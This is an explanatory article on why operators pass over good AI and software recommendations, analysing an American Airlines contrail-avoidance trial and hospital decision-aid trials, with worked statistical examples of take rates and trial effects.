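# Why operators ignore good AI recommendations in high-stakes work

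## What it means to ignore a good recommendation

In many kinds of high-stakes work, software recommends actions to people, such as a route to a flight dispatcher, a dose to a doctor, a bail decision to a judge or a patrol area to a police officer. The operator, the person who makes or approves the decision, can usually accept the recommendation, change it or ignore it. Operators often ignore recommendations that would have helped. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at American Airlines in which software drew up flight plans to avoid contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and warm the climate. Dispatchers released only 15.4% of those plans. The adoption gap is the difference between how often a system offers a good recommendation and how often someone carries it out.

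The word "adoption" can mean several things, which Yu and Talwalkar (2025) distinguish in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, drawing on 16 interviews in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. A hospital can buy a tool, a doctor there can make a habit of consulting it, and the doctor can then drop a first judgement in favour of the tool's. Researchers call this last step reliance. Most research on how people work with AI measures reliance, so it starts with people who already have the recommendation in front of them and leaves out doctors who never open the tool.

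### The steps of uptake

At least five things have to happen before a good recommendation changes anything. The system has to produce it, which takes the right data at the right time. The operator has to see it, examine it closely enough to judge whether it fits the case, and accept it. Then somebody has to carry it out, often someone other than the operator, such as the nurse who gives the dose or the crew that flies the route.

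In a hypothetical hospital, software proposes a lower dose of a drug for patients with failing kidneys. Over a year, 1,000 patients would do better on the lower dose, but without the software their doctors would prescribe the full dose.

| Step | Share that passes | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The software produces the recommendation | 90% | 900 |
| The doctor sees it | 80% | 720 |
| The doctor examines it | 70% | 504 |
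| The doctor accepts it | 75% | 378 |
| The ward gives the lower dose | 85% | 321 |

No step loses more than 30% of what reaches it, yet two patients in three get the wrong dose because the rates multiply: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.85 is about 0.32. Fixing one step has a limited effect. If every doctor who examined the recommendation accepted it, the total who benefit would rise only to 428 of the 1,000 patients. For 800 to benefit, each of the five steps would have to pass nearly 96% of what reaches it, assuming equal losses.

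This pattern was known in medicine well before AI was used there. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe a "leaky pipe" of seven steps, from the clinician's awareness of the evidence to the patient's taking the treatment. Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, gathered 11 studies covering 29 guideline recommendations and found losses at every step they examined, with median adherence of 34% at the end. The largest loss for drug recommendations came between adopting the advice and adhering to it, while for medical management recommendations it came earlier, between knowing of the advice and agreeing with it. A campaign to persuade doctors would therefore suit medical management recommendations but do little for drug recommendations. Because guidelines are general, the losses may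 occur at different steps when an AI makes a recommendation about a single patient.

Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, derive a similar chain from studies of shared health records, in which a clinician interacts with the system, retrieves information, decides, and acts before an outcome changes. They conclude that evaluators need to measure at several points along the chain. If patients fare no better, the cause may be poor records at the start, or an organisation that cannot turn good information into different care.

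### What the measures count

The take rate is the share of offered recommendations that operators choose to use. In the invented hospital, it is 378 out of 900, or 42%. Dividing the same 378 by only the recommendations that doctors saw would give 52.5%, and dividing it by only those they examined would give 75%. Two published take rates are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same kind of denominator.

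An override is a decision that departs from a recommendation the operator has seen. In 126 of the hospital's 342 overrides, the doctor examined the recommendation and rejected it. In the other 216, the doctor saw it but did not examine it. A computer log may record both kinds as the same click. *Beyond the threshold*, an article on clinical guidelines and decision support, warns of a related error, in which a study that measures only compliance counts a doctor as a non-user even if the doctor consulted the guideline and correctly decided that it did not apply.

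Agreement can also mislead, because some operators would have made the recommended choice anyway. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that a tool can record its recommendations without showing them to the operator. Researchers can then measure how often operators make the same decision unaided.

None of these rates measures whether the tool does any good. Researchers test that with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets access to the tool. The intent-to-treat result compares everyone with access, whether or not they used the tool, with everyone without it. It estimates what a workplace would gain by introducing the tool to its current staff, with their current habits. The per-protocol result includes, from the group with access, only the cases in which people used the tool as intended,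 and is meant to estimate the effect of the recommended action itself. The two results can differ widely. As Wang and Baiocchi note, a tool of this kind affects a patient only through a human decision, so a trial that finds no benefit may have tested good advice that was delivered to the doctor in an unhelpful way.

### Why users differ from non-users

A trial can assign a tool at random, but operators still choose when to use it, and those choices are not random. In interviews after the airline trial, dispatchers told Sankar and colleagues that they released fewer contrail-avoiding plans when they were busy. Storms and turbulence make dispatchers busy, and the same weather may affect how readily contrails form. Flights that followed the recommended plans might therefore have formed more or fewer contrails than the rest, whatever plan they flew.

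The invented hospital shows how large such a distortion can be. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients arrive on quiet shifts and half, who are sicker, on busy ones. The full dose harms 10% of patients on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones, and the lower dose halves the risk for every patient. Doctors follow the software for 240 patients on quiet shifts and only 80 on busy ones, for a total of 320 (rounded down from 321).

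In a control group of 1,000 similar patients whose doctors don't have the software, 150 come to harm. In the group whose doctors have it, 130 do, so the intent-to-treat reduction is 13%. Among the 320 patients who get the lower dose, 20 come to harm. That is 6.25%, compared with 15% in the control group, so the per-protocol reduction is 58%. But the lower dose cuts the risk by only 50%. The per-protocol figure is eight points too high because doctors use the tool mostly on patients who were already at lower risk.

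Randomisation makes it possible to recover the true effect. The group with the software had 20 fewer harmed patients than the control group, and all 20 must come from the 320 whose dose changed. Twenty of those 320 were harmed, so about 40 would have been harmed without the software, which means it halved the harm. This calculation works only if the software affected no other patients. It fails if doctors who have seen many recommendations begin to lower doses unprompted, or grow careless once the prompts stop. Wang and Baiocchi searched the literature for randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 of 274 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

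People may also use a tool more in harder cases. Bowden and Coiera's review includes Israeli hospitals where emergency doctors consulted patients' records more when they were under pressure. When users have the harder cases, a per-protocol comparison will make a tool look worse than it is.

### How a study can tell that a recommendation was good

So far we have assumed that the lower dose is right. In a real study, researchers have to show that it is, and every method of doing so has a flaw.

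One way to judge whether an ignored recommendation was good is to ask experts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts that doctors had overridden. In these studies, reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, drew up criteria from guidelines and published research and checked patients' charts against them. Their agreement with one another was very high, between 0.79 and 0.97 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the share of overridden drug-interaction alerts that reviewers thought doctors had been right to override ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies. Some of that spread must come from differences in the hospitals' alerts. High agreement shows only that reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way, and the criteria may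 be wrong. Reviewers also work largely from the chart, so they, like the software, miss facts that nobody wrote down.

Another way to judge whether a recommendation was good is to wait for the outcome. Outcomes are harder to dispute than opinions, but we see them only for the option somebody chose. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Single outcomes are also noisy, since a sound decision can end badly. Some outcomes come too late to be useful. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, imagine software that adjusts a ventilator to lower a patient's risk of dying within 90 days. They ask how anyone could establish that one adjustment was "good", given everything else that happens to the patient in that time. They advise breaking such problems into parts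 with outcomes a day or two away.

A researcher can also compare the recommendation with the alternative for the same case. Sankar and colleagues did this for flights that left on contrail-avoiding plans, comparing each plan with an ordinary one that the software had generated for the same flight. The aircraft and the weather are then identical, and differences in how busy dispatchers were no longer affect the comparison. But nobody flew the ordinary plan, so satellites couldn't observe its contrails, and the researchers had to score it with the same forecast that had shaped the recommendation. This would make the comparison nearly circular if the forecast were never checked against observations, but the researchers did check that it matched satellite observations on average.

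A randomised trial avoids much of this, but it can show only that recommendations do good on average, not whether a competent operator should have refused a particular recommendation.

### When the operator knows something the system does not

Operators are sometimes right to refuse a recommendation, usually because they have private information, meaning facts that the system lacks. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed include many examples among doctors' reasons for overriding alerts: the patient had already taken the two drugs together without trouble, the medication list was out of date, the recorded allergy was a mistake, or the record lacked the body weight on which the system based its dose warning. In each case, the software's output may have followed correctly from the data it had. The professionals whom Yu and Talwalkar interviewed held more generally that years of practice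 supply context no model captures.

A tool's accuracy does not settle whether a given override was a mistake. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are right. A doctor who knows the patients overrides 12, catching 8 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly rejecting 4 good ones, so two thirds of the overrides are correct. If the doctor's own choice is right in those eight cases, doctor and tool together get 94 cases right, four more than the tool alone. A second doctor overrides 12 at random, and about 11 of those overrides will be errors. Both doctors use the same tool and override it equally often, so telling them apart requires reviewing the individual cases.

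An operator can go wrong by refusing good advice or by taking bad advice, so a study has to judge both the recommendation and the response to it. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) assessed both for a medication system in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*.

### Disuse and misuse

The standard names for these errors come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and misuse is over-reliance on it. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard to how this affects the people who work with the machine. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both disuse and misuse, so an operator may neglect a tool because of a decision that a designer or manager made.

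In their account, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers overlooked the base rate, which is how often the danger actually occurs. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one case in 1,000, and an alarm catches it every time but also goes off in 5% of the cases without it. Out of 1,000 cases, the alarm will go off about 51 times, and about 50 of those will be false. An operator who learns to give it less attention is responding reasonably to its record, but will sooner or later miss a real danger. In medicine, this loss of attention is called alert fatigue.

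Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) narrowed the definitions of disuse and misuse in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Failing to rely on an aid counts as disuse only if relying on it would have led to a better outcome. Relying on an aid counts as misuse only if the outcome would have been better without it. An override can therefore be called disuse only after someone has shown that the recommendation was good, which is difficult.

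They also measured both errors. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and had to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. A computer aid, accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the group, gave its answer first. The students' error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right. The first figure measures misuse and the second disuse, but only roughly, because both must include mistakes the students would have made without the aid.

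In companion experiments, the students answered first and saw the aid's answer afterwards. At the end, they chose whether a small reward should depend on their own answers or on the aid's. Even among students who had learned that the aid had performed far better than they had, 81% bet on themselves. Later researchers call this preference algorithm aversion. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the students said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Besides changing the order of the answers, these experiments measured a bet on the whole performance, whereas the other set-up measured answers to single slides.

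## An airline trial in which dispatchers passed over most contrail-avoiding plans

Most contrails disappear quickly, but where the air is cold and humid enough for ice to grow, a contrail can spread into a thin sheet of cloud and last for hours. The cloud traps heat, which warms the planet at night. By day it also reflects sunlight, so its net effect may be close to zero or even cooling. *Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation* (Sonabend-W, Elkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical size of these humid regions as about 150 km across and several hundred metres deep, so an aircraft can usually avoid one by flying above or below it. About 90% of flights miss these regions altogether, according to Sankar and colleagues.

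Avoiding contrails should be cheap, because only a few flights have to change, and only slightly. In 2025 American Airlines, Google, the flight-planning company Flightkeys and the non-profit research group Contrails.org tested whether dispatchers would do it as part of their ordinary work.

### The dispatcher's job

Before an airliner leaves, a dispatcher works out its route, fuel and payload, and the airports it could divert to. By law, the dispatcher shares responsibility for the flight with the captain. Both must sign the release, and either can delay, cancel or divert the flight for safety. Once the flight is in the air, the dispatcher tracks it, passes on updates about weather and air traffic, and suggests route changes. Alan Pechman, the airline's dispatch manager, points out in *The Flight Dispatcher role* that a captain has one flight to think about while a dispatcher has many.

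Two days before the trial began, the airline sent its dispatchers a bulletin asking them to consider the contrail plan as they would any other, weighing the weather, the fuel and the arrival time. It did not ask them to assess the plan's effect on the climate, so their task covered everything that might count against a contrail plan but not its one advantage. Their priorities were safety, then efficiency, then contrails. Taking part was voluntary for dispatchers and for captains, who could turn down a contrail plan that a dispatcher had released.

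Pechman writes that the airline hoped for 200 avoidance flights, but would have considered the trial a success with fewer if it showed what made avoidance difficult. Since 1,232 flights turned out to be eligible, a take rate of 16% would have met the target, so a low take rate was not far from what the airline had hoped for.

### From forecast to flight plan

The recommendation was based on a forecast from a model that Google had trained on satellite images of past contrails, matched with the weather in which they formed. The model uses an ordinary weather forecast to estimate how likely an aircraft is to leave a contrail visible to a satellite. The researchers multiplied that probability by the average warming from contrails at the same time of day, season and latitude, so contrails likely to last through the night counted heavily and daytime ones very little. They set the forecast to zero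 east of 30° west, roughly the middle of the Atlantic, because they could not check the results there with their chosen satellite.

Flightkeys' optimiser looks for the cheapest way to make a flight, adding up the costs of fuel, delays and the fees that countries charge for crossing their airspace. For the trial, it also added $50 for each tonne of warming, with the contrails' effect converted into an equivalent weight of carbon dioxide. Suppose the ordinary plan would cause 12 tonnes of warming and a lower route only 2. The added charge would be $600 for the ordinary plan and $100 for the lower route, so the optimiser would pick the lower route if the extra fuel, time and fees came to less than $500. Otherwise, it would leave the contrail in the plan. The $50 charge existed only in the optimiser's calculations, and the data scientist Hannah Ritchie notes in *Technology can cut plane contrails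 by two-thirds* that dispatchers had neither an obligation nor an incentive to choose the contrail-avoiding plan.

Flights were eligible only if their ordinary plan would cause at least 10 tonnes of warming. The researchers chose that threshold after looking at simulated plans for 95 earlier flights, to exclude those the optimiser could improve only slightly. This removed many of the weakest recommendations before dispatchers saw any.

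On the dispatcher's screen, an eligible flight had a text label and an orange border. The dispatcher could open one contrail plan and one or more ordinary plans. A dispatcher who took no extra step to address contrails would release an ordinary plan. If the dispatcher released the contrail plan, the crew received it with a remark that it took contrails into account.

### The trial and its results

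The trial covered American's overnight flights from the United States to Europe and ran for 17 weeks, from 15 January to 13 May 2025. The researchers excluded the first week from the analysis. Every two or three weeks, they randomly assigned each of 28 city pairs, such as Miami to Madrid, rather than individual flights, to the treatment or control group. In the control group, dispatchers saw no contrail plan and no coloured border. After the trial, an automated system searched satellite images for contrails and matched them to flights by working out where the wind would have carried each aircraft's exhaust.

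Of the 1,232 eligible flights in the treatment group, dispatchers released 190 with the contrail plan, a take rate of 15.4%. Crews flew 112 of those as planned. The contrail rate, the share of the distance flown that left a visible contrail, was 11.6% lower in the whole treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 20.3%), which is the intent-to-treat result. The rate was 29.5% lower for the 190 flights released with the contrail plan and 62.0% lower (47.1% to 75.3%) for the 112 flown as planned, the per-protocol result. All three reductions account for the mix of aircraft types.

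Google's *Our new study explores how AI can reduce the climate impact*, a short public summary, reports the 62% cut in contrails but omits the take rate. Buntz (2026), in *Google's AI cut contrails 62% on American Airlines flights*, calls that rate, 112 of roughly 1,200 flights, arguably the most important number in the study.

Dispatchers' decisions accounted for most of the unused contrail-avoiding plans. If crews had flown every contrail plan that dispatchers released, the number of flights on such plans would have risen only from 112 to 190. If dispatchers had released every contrail plan and crews had followed 59% of them, as they did in the trial, the number would have been about 726.

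The preprint's text says that 7.8% of eligible flights followed a contrail plan, which needs correcting. That share would be 96 flights, but the abstract and tables give 112 of 1,232, or 9.1%. The text also says that crews did not fly about half of the 190 released plans as planned. That fits a count of 96, which leaves 94 plans, better than a count of 112, which leaves 78, or 41%. Both statements may date from an earlier count. Neither of the journal's two referees asked about the mismatch, and Sankar and colleagues did not explain it in the replies they published in July 2026. The figure of 28 city pairs has a similar problem, since the paper's week-by-week schedule lists 33.

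### Why 11.6% is probably too high

The intent-to-treat result can be checked with the reasoning used for the invented hospital. If a contrail plan matters only when a dispatcher releases it, 15.4% of the flights must account for the whole 11.6% reduction, so they would have had to cut their contrails by 11.6 ÷ 15.4, or 75%. The satellite images show a reduction of 29.5%. If only the 112 flights that followed their plans made a difference, they would have had to cut their contrails by 11.6 × 11, or about 128%, which is impossible.

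The contrail distances in Sankar and colleagues' appendix show where the difference arose. The last column and the figures for flights that did not use or did not follow the contrail plan were calculated by dividing and subtracting the paper's totals.

| Flights | Number | Visible contrail (km) | Per flight (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1,172 | 299,317 | 255 |
| Treatment group | 1,232 | 281,214 | 228 |
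| Dispatcher released an ordinary plan | 1,042 | 248,991 | 239 |
| Dispatcher released the contrail plan, crew departed from it | 78 | 21,583 | 277 |
| Dispatcher released the contrail plan, crew followed it | 112 | 10,640 | 95 |

If the 1,232 treatment flights had each left as much contrail as the average control flight, they would have left about 314,600 km in total. They left about 33,400 km less. The 112 flights that followed the contrail plan account for about 18,000 km of that reduction, while the 78 in between left about 1,700 km more than expected. The 1,042 flights that left on ordinary plans account for the other 17,100 km, so about half of the apparent reduction came from flights where nobody used the recommendation.

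Partial avoidance could explain some of this. A crew that departs from a contrail plan may still avoid part of the humid air, but the 78 flights whose crews did so left more contrail than the control flights, so they don't support this explanation. Dispatchers who had looked at the contrail map might also have adjusted ordinary plans to avoid the worst regions. That would fit the slightly lower figure for the 1,042 flights, but the paper's summary of the dispatchers' interviews gives no sign of it.

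Self-selection does not explain the result either. The flights dispatchers passed over left less contrail than the control average. They should have left more if dispatchers had saved the contrail plans for flights that would have left few contrails anyway.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups differed for reasons unrelated to the software. The city-pair schedule amounts to fewer than 200 separate random assignments, whereas with about 2,400, such differences would mostly have cancelled out. New York to London Heathrow, for instance, stayed in the control group from week 5 to the end. Boeing 777s made up 74% of the control flights and 50% of the treatment flights, and Boeing 787s made up the rest. Adjusting for aircraft type leaves the 11.6% unchanged, but it cannot correct for differences in routes or in the weather along them.

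Even after adjustment for aircraft type, the treatment group burned 0.55% less fuel than the control group, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Contrail-avoiding plans should, if anything, use slightly more fuel. Sankar and colleagues attribute this to remaining differences between the groups, and such differences could also have affected the contrail results.

Another problem is that the significance test shuffles individual flights between the groups, as though each had been randomised separately. Flights on the same route in the same fortnight share much of their weather, so they provide less information than the same number of independent flights. The published interval is already wide, and it probably understates the true uncertainty.

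The second referee questioned the width of the interval and asked whether routes, weather and loads had influenced the contrail result. Sankar and colleagues replied by citing their comparison of contrail plans with ordinary plans for the same flights. But that comparison covered only the 190 flights that left on contrail plans, so it supports the claim that the plans work without strengthening the 11.6% figure.

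The same comparison does give a better estimate of what the trial achieved. By that comparison, expected contrail distance fell by 25.0% for the 190 flights and 49.2% for the 112, which comes to 3.9% and 4.5% when spread over all 1,232 flights. The satellite figures of 29.5% and 62.0%, spread the same way, come to 4.5% and 5.6%. Offering the plans therefore probably cut contrails by around 5%, which is less than half the headline figure but well within its confidence interval.

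### Were the plans good ones?

The 62.0% is probably somewhat too high as well, because of how the researchers decided which crews had followed their plans. They compared the forecast warming per kilometre on the path flown with that on the plan, and accepted a difference equivalent to about 5 tonnes over a 5,000 km crossing. A crew could therefore stray from the plan and pass if there was no humid air nearby, but fail if it strayed by the same amount into a large humid region. This tends to put flights with little contrail risk in the successful group and those with a great deal in the other, which may be why the 78 flights did worse than the control group. The 49.2% from the same-flight comparison is less affected by this problem, but it depends on the forecast. Following a contrail plan probably removed between half and three fifths of the visible contrail.

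The first referee mainly questioned whether this helped the climate as much. The preprint reported a 69.3% cut in warming on the 112 flights, using average warming values for the place and time. The referee thought such averages meaningless for single flights, because the weather on the day largely determines how much a contrail warms, and wanted the tables removed. Sankar and colleagues kept them, answering that they assign warming only where a satellite has seen a contrail, so the estimate already reflects the day's weather. They also added a second estimate, simulating every observed contrail in ten versions of that day's weather forecast, which gave a reduction of 83.0%. This answers much of the objection, but both estimates still depend on models of how a contrail warms, whereas the contrail distance was measured.

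Satellites miss some contrails too, particularly young and narrow ones. Sankar and colleagues quote simulations in which, under clear skies, contrails that are visible at some point make up only 57% of contrail distance but trap 97% of the heat. If that is right, the contrails that are never visible trap little heat.

Researchers also disagree about how much contrails matter. Buntz cites a 2025 paper, led by the atmospheric scientist Andreas Petzold, that found more than 80% of long-lived contrails form inside existing high cloud, where they may add little warming or even cool. David Lee, who led the most influential assessment of aviation's effect on the climate, has warned against treating contrail avoidance as an easy win. Dispatchers did not mention such doubts in their interviews, but the doubts affect any estimate of how much the airline lost when dispatchers passed over a plan.

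The contrail-avoiding plans that dispatchers chose seem to have required little extra fuel. The 112 flights burned 0.02% more than the control group, with an interval from 1.17% less to 1.16% more. The researchers' simulated fuel figures for the same flights also showed no significant difference between the contrail plan and an ordinary one. The trial was far too small to detect the 0.1% to 0.2% increase that earlier simulations estimated across an airline's flights. Ritchie suspects that dispatchers accepted contrail plans mainly when the detour was small. The trial would then understate the extra fuel needed to avoid contrails, because the plans dispatchers passed over may have required more.

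### Why dispatchers passed them over

In the interviews, dispatchers mentioned their workload and also said that some contrail plans had the aircraft descend and climb again mid-flight. These changes are safe, and crews coordinate them with air traffic control, but dispatchers and crews disliked them. The plans often need them because humid regions are wide and shallow, so an aircraft can often avoid one by changing altitude.

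The second difficulty was the software. Aircraft crossing the North Atlantic often follow the Organised Track System, a set of preferred routes over the ocean, and American likes its flights to keep to them. Flightkeys has features that make this easy, but for technical reasons they did not work with contrail plans during the trial. A contrail plan near the tracks therefore meant extra manual work for dispatchers who already had several flights to look after, although the organisers had wanted their help without adding to their workload. In many cases, dispatchers whose flights would pass near the tracks did not attempt contrail avoidance.

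Dispatchers also could not see how high the contrail regions reached, because the display showed them only from above. A plan that dropped 2,000 feet for an hour might have a good reason to do so, but dispatchers could not see it. They often adjust software's plans by hand, and in two or three cases the lack of a side view led them to unknowingly send a flight through the region its contrail plan was meant to avoid.

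Dispatchers also turned down contrail-avoiding plans because of turbulence. Safety was the top priority, so a dispatcher who rejects a plan because it leads through rough air is doing the job correctly. Researchers do not yet know how often turbulence and contrails occur in the same places. If they often do, avoiding one could sometimes mean avoiding both, but contrails may instead form in smooth air, in which case avoiding them could take flights into turbulence.

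A recommendation could also be out of date by the time a dispatcher saw it, because the software began planning about 24 hours before departure and dispatchers came to the flight later. A flight might exceed the 10-tonne threshold at first and fall below it when the forecast changed, in which case passing over the contrail plan would have given up little benefit.

Dispatchers were right to reject a plan that led into turbulence, because it was a bad recommendation. But a plan that a busy dispatcher never opened may have been good, in which case the failure to use it was disuse in the strict sense. The paper does not report how many dispatchers the researchers interviewed or how many of the 1,042 flights each reason accounts for. The share of good plans that went unused could therefore be well below the 84.6% that dispatchers did not release.

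The take rate also varied widely between dispatchers and between city pairs. Personal attitudes may explain part of that. The paper's acknowledgements thank four dispatchers by name for releasing many contrail flights, which suggests that a few enthusiasts released a good part of the 190. But dispatchers did not all handle the same routes, and a dispatcher with many flights near the ocean tracks would have had a low take rate whatever their attitude. Comparing dispatchers on the same route would help to separate the effect of attitude from the effect of route.

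The airline's public account was more positive. Newsday reported in March 2026 that Jill Blickstein, American's vice president of sustainability, said the trial had shown it was not difficult for dispatchers and pilots to file and fly the alternative plans. That may be true of the flights that used those plans. The first referee agreed that avoidance was feasible under certain circumstances, "namely when the dispatcher does not have other problems to solve". Sankar and colleagues changed their conclusion from "operationally feasible" to "operationally feasible in realistic circumstances". This does not fully concede the referee's point, because realistic circumstances include dispatchers having other problems to solve.

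### What the researchers would change

Most of the remedies that Sankar and colleagues propose follow from the interviews. They would give dispatchers a side view of the contrail regions, so that the reason for a change of altitude is clear. They would show the same information on the tablet-style "electronic flight bags" that crews carry, in the hope that more crews would follow the plan. They also want the planning software to deal better with forecasts that change during the day and to automate more of the dispatchers' work. Finally, they suggest that if an airline adopted contrail avoidance throughout its network, dispatchers might see only plans that already take contrails into account.

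The trial used one display and one set of rules and tested none of these changes, so their individual effects on the take rate are unknown. Better information in the cockpit could help only after a dispatcher had released a plan, which in this trial means the 78 flights whose crews deviated from it. Changes to the dispatcher's screen or workload could affect the other 1,042 flights, though the side view would not help a dispatcher too busy to open the plan. Restoring the missing ocean-track features seems most likely to help, because it would remove a known obstacle without requiring anyone to change their mind.

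Ritchie expects that an obligation or an incentive would raise uptake, and that familiarity would too, because the plans were new to the dispatchers. That is plausible, but this trial offers no direct evidence for it either. Seventeen weeks might have been long enough to see whether dispatchers accepted more plans over time, but the paper does not report weekly uptake.

For later trials, the researchers recommend randomising more often to address the imbalance between the groups. They also suggest trials led by air traffic controllers or coordinated among several airlines. American has not yet made contrail avoidance part of its routine planning.

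### Trials that picked their flights first

Earlier trials reported larger effects and avoided this problem, largely because they did not leave the choice to the dispatcher on duty. Sonabend-W and colleagues describe a 2023 test by American and Google with ten senior pilots. About two days ahead, the researchers hand-picked flights whose outbound and return legs would both pass near the same humid region. They randomly assigned the crew to avoid the region on one of the two legs. The 22 flights that tried to avoid contrails left 4 visible ones, compared with 11 for the other 22. The adjusted flights produced 54% less contrail per kilometre flown, and each used about 2% more fuel.

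The earlier trial was well designed, because the same aircraft met nearly the same weather an hour or two apart. But it was small, and the researchers deliberately made compliance easy. Crews only had to delay a climb or begin a descent early near an airport, which partly explains why so many did as the researchers asked. Google says that finding the right flights took hours of manual coordination. The 2025 trial removed that work by building the forecast into the planning software, which left the decision to people who had not joined out of enthusiasm.

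Air traffic controllers can also move aircraft to avoid contrails. In 2021, controllers at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, which manages high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, moved aircraft up or down on alternate days when they expected persistent contrails. This didn't require dispatchers to choose contrail-avoiding plans, but an airline can't do it alone because it doesn't control the airspace.

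Another approach is to recommend changes to fewer flights. Buntz reports that the French airline Amelia and the technology company Thales changed just 59 of more than 6,400 flights in 2025 and avoided over 2,000 tonnes of warming. That averages at least 34 tonnes a flight, more than three times the minimum for eligibility in the American trial. If an airline recommends changes only for flights like these, its dispatchers have fewer recommendations to consider and a better reason to accept each one.

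*Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* (Armada and Vogler, 2026) reports that Google and the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific targeted more than 100 flights, of which more than 80 followed contrail-avoiding routes. Google estimates from satellite images that this cut the warming from those flights' contrails by roughly 40%. The uptake looks far higher than the 9.1% in the American trial.

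The two figures measure different things, however, because American's denominator is every flight that crossed a fixed threshold on the chosen routes, regardless of who was dispatching it or how busy they were, while Cathay's is a list of flights already picked for the trial. It is also unclear whether anyone turned down the other flights on Cathay's list. GreenAir News writes that the partners "selected" over 80 of the targeted flights to follow the routes. If that is accurate, the number may reflect the organisers' choices as much as the operators' consent. The exact share is unknown because both totals are given only as "more than" a certain number.

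Cathay also delivered the forecast differently, sending updates over in-flight Wi-Fi to the electronic folder its pilots already use, so crews could see the reason for a change of height while flying. This is close to what Sankar and colleagues recommend for the cockpit. It may have helped, but Cathay changed the information, the routes and how flights were chosen all at once, and there is no mention of a control group or randomisation in the published account. According to that account, more than half of the total reduction came from a single route, Hong Kong to Singapore. Cathay's 40% is an estimate of warming, while the American 62.0% is a measurement of contrail distance, so the lower figure is not evidence that Cathay's plans worked less well.

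A larger British trial, Operation Blue Skies, will again take the choice away from dispatchers. According to Fortune (2026), air traffic controllers will tell some flights to climb or descend by up to 2,000 feet during test periods this winter and next. The trial covers the Shanwick area, the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor, which accounts for about 5% of the world's contrail warming, according to Imperial College London's *World's first trial to test if flightpath changes could cut aviation's climate*.

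## Hospital trials in which clinicians used AI tools less over time

The American Airlines researchers didn't publish weekly acceptance rates, so we can't tell whether dispatchers accepted the contrail plans more or less often over time. Hospitals can track such changes more easily because their record systems log each time a clinician opens a tool. In two trials reported in 2026, use fell by half or more within three months. We can't learn from the logs what doctors would have thought of a tool's advice if they had opened it.

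### A decision aid in an emergency department

Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel, developed SHAKED, a decision aid that combines several large language models. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), the software goes through the history and test results of every patient in the department, suggests diagnoses and treatments, ranks patients for scans, and alerts doctors to patients who may soon get worse. Doctors review every recommendation and make the final decision.

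*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors in one wing of an emergency department had an AI tool called SHAKED for four weeks, while those in a parallel wing worked without it. The two wings treated 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The length of stay was 4.9 hours in both wings. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the wing with SHAKED, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

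In July, Technion UK reported that the developers believed SHAKED had achieved larger savings, cutting the time needed to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. The trial does not support the first claim, although its measure, length of stay, also covers patients who go home. The second claim is easier to reconcile with the trial, because the 9.4-minute saving is an average over all patients in the wing, including those whose doctors never opened the tool. If doctors used it for about half of the patients, and it made no difference to the others, it would have saved about 19 minutes for each patient it was used for.

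That calculation is valid only if the wings were otherwise alike, and patients were not randomly assigned to them. The registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, describes an observational study. One wing may have had sicker patients or faster specialists.

The reviewers found one inappropriate output in a sample of 100, so the true share could be as high as 5%. More importantly, an appropriate output adds nothing if the doctor was about to do the same thing anyway, and a doctor who stops opening such outputs loses very little. To count the drop in use as disuse, the researchers would have to show how often SHAKED would have improved a decision.

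### Fatigue, crowding and fading novelty

Doctors also used SHAKED less as a shift went on. The odds that a doctor used it fell by 28% with each additional hour (Yesil; odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If a doctor opened the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, the odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. An hour later they would be 1.5 × 0.72, or 1.08, which corresponds to 52% of patients, a drop of eight percentage points.

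The effect compounds, because each further hour multiplies the odds by 0.72 again.

| Hours into the shift | Odds of opening the tool | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 10% |

Across the confidence interval, the share after eight hours would range from 3% to 25%. The calculation also assumes that every hour has the same effect, but use might hold steady for most of a shift and then fall sharply.

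Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the study measured hours rather than fatigue itself, and other things also change over those hours. An emergency department often fills up during the day, and Yesil's article mentions crowding as a reason for dropping the software. A doctor also accumulates patients waiting for results, and may leave decisions about late arrivals to the next shift.

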